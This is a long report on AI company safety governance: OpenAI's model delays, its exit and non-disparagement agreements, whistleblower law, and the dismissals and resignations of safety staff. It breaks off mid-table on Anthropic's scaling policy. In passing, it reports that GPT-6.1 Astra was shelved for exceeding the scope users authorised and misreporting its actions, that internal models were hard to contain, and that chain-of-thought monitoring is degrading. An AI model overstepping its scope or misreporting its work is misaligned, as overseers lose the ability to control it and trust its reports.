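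### Models the companies held back in 2026

Both companies postponed models in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same article, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that both companies were moving too fast "to do things well" and that this explained that summer's security incidents. The delay lasted about a month. By early September, OpenAI was rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra, according to Fortune (2026), and later that month it released two more, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It also planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the pace as "breakneck".

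OpenAI then cancelled the October launch, confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is hard to supervise, particularly if its main selling point is working for long periods without help.

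This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, because a named executive gave specific reasons and the company dropped a planned product. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the launch date was set first and the testers had to fit around it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores behind the decision, the pass mark, or how long the tests took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether the same standard would have stopped earlier models.

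Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies even if every decision so far has been correct, because a company that sets its own release standards can also lower them.

Anthropic announced its delays on November 30, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start from November to January. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous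 requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. Some news reports conflated these decisions. Johnson's headline linked the six-week delay to security work on the latest model, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the training delay as a pause on release.

Postponing pretraining does not give anyone more time with a finished model, though it may give staff time to prepare better tests and safeguards. The pause on releases does extend the time before customers get a model, but Amodei did not say which models it covers or how long it would last.

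Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the training to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company wanted to hold itself to a "higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

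Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic loses less than six weeks of work, because smaller experiments continue. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expected these experiments to recover "some (but far from all)" of the time. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

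The evidence for the training delay is Anthropic's own account. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing when its last large pretraining run ended and how it used the chips reserved for the next one.

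## Exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticising their employer

Most of the testers who complained about short testing periods would not give their names. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 had an especially strong reason to be careful, because they had to give up either pay they had already earned or the right to criticise the company. Anthropic also asked some departing staff to make secret promises not to criticise it, though in the one case known in detail it offered extra money and did not threaten pay already earned.

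### How OpenAI's agreement worked

OpenAI staff often receive most of their expected pay as equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. The units vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule set in the contract. Vox explained in May 2024 that staff assume vested equity, like salary already paid, cannot be taken back. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so a person's units could be worth millions of dollars.

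When someone resigned, OpenAI sent them a general release, which waives legal claims against the company. They had 60 days to sign it or lose their vested units. The employment contract disclosed this condition, but *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the contract mentioned only a general release. New employees had no way of knowing that the release would contain a non-disparagement clause, which would forbid them to criticise the company.

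On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Another term barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

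A week is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on long, complex papers, and most people signed. One man who refused and sought legal advice then received a different threat. If he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their units, and he might be unable to sell his for years. Under this threat, the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

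The agreement might not have held up in court. A contributor to the forum discussion, who had not seen the contracts or researched California law, argued that a contract normally requires each side to give something new, whereas OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) reports that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal regulator, had also restricted such clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though its decision does not apply to supervisors. But even an unenforceable threat could deter former employees, because challenging it would have meant fighting a very rich company with much of their own wealth at stake.

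### Why the clause itself was secret

The secrecy term did as much damage as the ban on criticism. If outsiders had known about the ban, they could have given less weight to the silence of former staff, and people considering a job at OpenAI could have asked for better terms. Instead, each departing employee received the papers alone and could not learn from people who had already signed. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* said that hundreds of former staff were under the clause and that many current employees did not know it existed.

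The secrecy could also hide conflicts of interest. If a former OpenAI researcher who had signed went on to advise a government about AI, or to test models for an external evaluator, they could praise OpenAI but not criticise it, and they could not tell their new employer why.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit over safety, refused to sign the exit agreement. He confirmed publicly that this had meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum, which he was free to say because he had not accepted the secrecy term. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which would mean that Kokotajlo kept his, though he had good reason to expect to lose it when he refused.

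### The company papers and Altman's denial

OpenAI first told Piper in a statement that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. A spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

On May 18 Altman acknowledged on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

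Piper's second article, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox published several of them, including papers with executives' signatures.

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The leaver must sign a general release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | A secret lifelong ban on criticism, in return for equity the leaver already held | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
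| Incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, April 10, 2023 | Vested equity lapses without a release; OpenAI may cut a dismissed person's holding to zero and decide who joins tender offers | Sam Altman |

Thirteen months before his apology, Altman signed incorporation papers that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know, but they establish only that he had the chance to know. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read this one closely. "This was happening" could also refer to the way staff were using the power, which he would not have learned from the papers. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

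Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter with his signature stated the condition plainly. He did accept blame, writing that it was "on me" that the provision had lasted so long.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit damaged the company. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

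The court never considered the accusation in that form. The declaration accompanied a brief that former employees wanted to submit, and the judge refused permission because the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. The refusal was not a ruling on whether Markov was right. Documents and OpenAI's own admission are very strong evidence that the company made the threats. The evidence about what Altman knew consists of a signature, a denial and one former employee's accusation.

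### Whom OpenAI released

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released "a majority" of past employees from the clause.

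Quartz reported that OpenAI did not release former staff from non-disparagement clauses that were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people this covers. Companies usually agree to mutual terms with people who have enough standing to negotiate, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff quiet.

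The company later described the release inconsistently. In a letter to US senators at the end of July, Kwon still included the exception for mutual agreements (NDTV, 2024). The same week, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said OpenAI had voided the provisions in May for "all current and former employees", according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post article reprinted by Press Herald. Her statement was inaccurate if the exception still applied.

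Outsiders had no easy way to check who had received the message. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if OpenAI had left out some prominent safety researchers, they would still be unable to say so. This was speculation, and nobody has produced evidence that it happened, but few people had publicly confirmed their release by the time the post on canaries appeared. That post took its name from the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret order for customer data. The company deletes the statement if such an order arrives, so readers can infer that it has received one. Similarly, if former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company said so publicly, the silence of the others would be more informative.

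OpenAI also left the threat about tender offers partly unresolved. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. That assurance did not cover people who refused to sign or who criticised the company. When the senators asked specifically about tender offers, OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which is a separate issue.

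The release also left the duty of confidentiality in place, so a former employee may be free to call OpenAI reckless but not to describe the test result that led them to think so. When a group of current and former employees called in June 2024 for a right to warn the public, their allegations contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that agreements they had signed forbade them to say more.

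### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 news emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection law. The Washington Post (2024) obtained a seven-page letter about it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

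- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the terms broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The main legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Because the rule covers threats, OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled any equity would be incomplete. However, the rule protects only reports about securities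 matters. A researcher's concern that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would qualify only if, for example, the company had misled its investors about that risk.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The policy may have done so, but departing staff whose contracts threatened their equity could still reasonably have feared losing it if they spoke up.

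Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 asking for the revised agreements, the number of times staff had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. Grassley's staff had already requested records twice in July and, according to Press Herald, had not received the documents. No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may never have opened one, may have closed one without announcing it, or may still have one open.

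Even a successful complaint would have protected only some kinds of disclosure. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock as saying that the law protects California employees' reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to the press or private groups.

### Anthropic's secret agreements

Criticism of OpenAI soon led people to ask about Anthropic. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He said he knew this from private information he could not share. He said he was not aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

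The AI researcher Neel Nanda soon supported Habryka's second-hand claim with a first-hand account. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he confirmed that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement in return for a cash payment when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He wrote that the company had not threatened any earlier pay, though he had no equity for it to threaten. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered declining the deal. Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy terms when he asked.

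Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Habryka on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that it would still honour its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

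Habryka objected to part of the reply, which he read as suggesting that the old agreements had merely been unclear about secrecy. He wrote that the ones he had seen explicitly forbade people to mention the clause. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had ever offered such confidential agreements. The company thus conceded the main point, but only after others had raised it in public.

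No document or witness shows Anthropic threatening vested equity, which is a large difference from OpenAI. Nanda could have refused to sign and been no worse off, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing most of several years' pay. Nanda had no equity, so the case cannot show how Anthropic treated people who did. The only evidence on that is McCandlish's denial and the lack of any contrary account. Nobody has published a set of Anthropic's exit papers comparable to the OpenAI papers that Vox obtained.

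### How much silence can tell outsiders

Both companies' agreements make it harder to draw conclusions from former employees' silence. If ten people left a company knowing about a serious safety problem and all were free to talk, at least one would probably do so. Silence from all ten would therefore be modest evidence that there was no such problem.

If the problem exists and each of the ten independently has a 20% chance of speaking publicly about it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An outsider who initially put the chance of a problem at 50% should lower that estimate to about 10% after hearing nothing. If a secret agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that all ten stay silent rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the outsider should lower the estimate only to about 45%. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will still lower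 it to about 10%, which makes them far too confident that there is no problem.

Real people influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative. Many people who leave a company have no complaint, dislike publicity or want to stay on good terms with former colleagues, so their silence is not evidence of wrongdoing. The agreements also cannot explain every case. Piper linked them to the terse exits of OpenAI's safety leaders, but Leike, whose first message was just "I resigned", published his criticisms a few days later, on the morning of the day her article appeared.

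The agreements also skewed public comment, because people who had signed could still praise the company. Those most able to criticise it were people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, and they may have been unhappier than the average leaver. Even without such a clause, former staff who still hold equity have a financial reason to avoid damaging the company. The lack of public complaints from former OpenAI staff between 2019 and May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that the company's safeguards were working.

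## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and what happened to staff who spoke up

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in May 2024, but its former staff still had a duty of confidentiality. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), a letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies published on June 4, proposed four principles that would let staff take concerns to the company's board, regulators, independent experts and, if all else failed, the public. Parts of the proposal have since become company policy or California law. But most of the people who spoke up in 2026 did so in ways the law does not protect.

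### Who signed and why

Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. One of those five, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, a current one. Nanda's earlier job at Anthropic was the signatories' only connection to that company, which SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) listed among their employers. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

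The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, they said, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone outside the company.

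Ordinary whistleblower law gave AI staff little protection because it mainly covers people who report illegal acts. In 2024, no US law required AI companies to test for catastrophic risks before a release, so a researcher who thought a week of testing was far too short could cite only the company's own promises. By contrast, a worker who reports a missing safety valve at a chemical plant can usually cite a regulation that requires one.

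OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that staff already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have adopted the four principles as a set, though both have moved towards some of them.

### The four principles and the companies' policies

The first principle would bar companies from making or enforcing agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, and from punishing critics by interfering with pay they had already earned. Both companies have largely accepted this. Anthropic removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and promised, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The main exception is the mutual non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI left in force.

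The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" matters because people who use a hotline run by their employer have to trust that nobody will trace them. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns includes the hotline and recognises the right to go to government agencies. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its RSP, which it updated in March 2026. The October 2024 RSP had already promised an anonymous channel to the officer in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Neither company appears to offer an anonymous channel to independent experts.

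Anthropic's policy is also limited to breaches of the RSP, so an employee who thinks the RSP itself permits something dangerous needs another channel. Whenever Anthropic relaxes the RSP, the policy covers less conduct.

The third principle is that companies should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. A company can permit this in a written policy, but its commitment can be judged only by how it treats actual critics.

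The letter's fourth principle, the most contentious, would bar a company from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should never release more than necessary. Where no such process existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go public.

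Most employers would find this promise very hard to accept, because it would let each employee decide when the other channels had failed and which secrets to reveal. Some of those secrets are dangerous, such as the details of how a model helped plan a biological weapon. The signatories answered that a company could restrict public disclosure by building a channel that staff trusted. This gives companies a good reason to build one, but it does not settle who decides whether the channel is adequate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made the promise.

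### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends whistleblower protection to some reports of conduct that is dangerous but not illegal. It protects certain employees who report a frontier developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects them when they report a breach of SB 53.

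SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so its protection for reporting breaches also covers reports that a company has broken its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to a test for biological risks and managers skip it, a researcher can now report a violation of the law. In 2024 this would only have been a broken promise. If the company removes the test from its framework first, the researcher has to show that the danger is catastrophic, which is much harder.

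Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them on what happens to their reports, and regularly inform senior officers and directors. In court, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This burden on the company matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation and usually hold most of the documents.

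SB 53, however, protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. Nolan reported that these employees are protected only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, which excludes the press and private groups. An engineer who trains models may therefore have no protection under the law, and a safety researcher could lose it by taking a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

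The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting staff who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Staff could not sign this protection away. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it, and the bill does not appear to have passed since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

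### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. According to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about what he saw as the company's terrible cybersecurity and received no response. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI admonished him for doing so. It later fired him for leaking information. He said that nothing he had shared was confidential, that sharing it was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign.

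A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that July that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. This contradicts his account of what the company told him, and no document settles the matter. If his account is right, his case is worse than a dispute about leaking to outsiders, because employees should be able to report security problems to the directors.

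In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but a company may have a valid reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained.

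### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

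The three replied on October 8 in a letter that they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and also published. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking the information behind a news article about how hard it was to monitor Astra, and said the article had undermined their work.

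Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
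- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo also said OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including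 keeping its promise to give outside evaluators access. METR declined to comment.

The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the work with outside evaluators, which implies that this work was at least part of the problem. That fits what Korbak says he was told. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that, in the Hugging Face investigation, "internal policies were being developed in real time".

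OpenAI could show that it is right by producing the policies as they stood that summer and a list of the violations. It may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, but it could still give those details to the three people concerned. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. The researchers say they acted in good faith, as people in their position would be expected to say, and outsiders cannot inspect the messages they sent.

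Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from working with outsiders. A researcher who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may well talk to METR less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. A written rule would protect the company's secrets better than general caution, and staff would know what they could safely say.

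### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that Future Humanism (2026) compared to a warning flare. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not identify a test the company had skipped or a rule it had broken, so his letter is evidence of pressure inside Anthropic but not of a particular lapse.

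Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing towards an AI that could improve itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that his posts had 169 million views within five days. The Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. He told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

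Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI worked by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said were growing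 as the systems became more capable.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

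Trial and error is useful when mistakes are small and reversible, because nobody can predict everything millions of users will do with a product. It is much less useful if a single failure could be catastrophic. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because engineers have had decades to learn how reactors fail and have far less experience with AI agents. But that inexperience is also a reason to leave larger margins for error.

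### Warnings from serving staff

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, roughly a third of the total, and wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing". Every serving OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter had done so anonymously. But the letters made different requests, and asking a government to slow a whole industry is less risky for an employee than accusing their own managers, especially when so many colleagues also sign.

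Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

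The people Axios described risked more than those who signed the July letter, because they were discussing confidential models and their own employers. Because they are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many had seen the tests.

### What they saw and what they predict

Working at an AI company gives someone authority about events there, but much less about what AI will do in ten years.

| Person | What they could observe | What they judge or predict |
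|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | How OpenAI reacted to his memo, and what it said when it fired him | OpenAI's security was far too weak |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Their contacts with outsiders, the reasons OpenAI gave them, and a decline in how well people can monitor its models | The dismissals will frighten colleagues and could be used to end the work with METR |
| Mrinank Sharma | Pressures inside Anthropic | The world faces grave danger, and not only from AI |
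| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining work at both companies | Racing towards self-improving AI puts everyone's life at risk |
| David Robinson | How OpenAI prepared its launches and safety reports | Failures will grow as models become more capable |

The decline in monitoring is among the most useful of these observations, because other people can check it. Many models write out a "chain of thought", the reasoning that leads to an answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad behaviour. Korbak had investigated why this became less reliable in models of Astra's class. OpenAI's leadership and the people it fired agree about this problem, which is one of the main technical ones. Korbak's letter quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that the ability to monitor this reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

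In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet, presumably for controlling an AI much smarter than people. He leads the relevant research, so his remark is close to a company admission. He also put the risk of human extinction over the coming decade above 10%. That is an informed guess, and his position gives him no way to measure the risk. His colleagues' agreement does little to strengthen it, since they read the same research and talk to one another every day.

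### Whether open dissent is a good sign

One could argue that this dissent shows the companies are healthy, since outsiders would hear much less of it if staff feared for their jobs. Hubinger contradicted any reassuring account of Anthropic under his own name, and the chief executive largely agreed with a man who had just accused the company of irresponsibility. Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed a public letter.

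The opposite argument is that people go public because nobody inside the company acted on their concerns. Aschenbrenner's account supports this, since he wrote to colleagues and then to the board before the dispute became public. It is less clear how far Coxon or Robinson pressed their case internally before leaving. Some people also resign because they have come to think the whole project is wrong, and no reporting channel could have persuaded them to stay.

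Both arguments conflate whether staff can speak without punishment with whether speaking changes anything. Anthropic does well on the first question in the Coxon case. On the second, paddo points out that if Amodei agreed with Coxon, they cannot have been arguing about the facts. Amodei responded to the warning by publishing a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. A better hotline would not have helped, because the concern had already reached the top of the company, where management had a different view of what to do while competitors kept going. Anthropic did delay a large training run in November, but the pressure was public by then, so the delay is weak evidence about how well its internal channels work.

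OpenAI's record is more mixed. It did not stop its staff from signing the July letter, and it says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations. But it has still not shown them or the public which rules they broke, and Wang told former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". To show that their internal channels work, OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still work at the company.

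## Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but what counts as a breach depends on the policy's wording at the time. By May 2025 Anthropic had revised the 2023 original three times. Critics accused the company of weakening its promises in two of those revisions without clearly telling the public. Anthropic replaced the policy with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026.

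The more serious accusation is about whether Anthropic's security met the promised standard on a particular day, which the published versions cannot show.

### Version 1.0: levels, a pause and a promise about ASL-4

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. The ASLs deal only with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

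| Level | The model | Main safeguards in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously poses no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves; train the model to refuse harmful requests |
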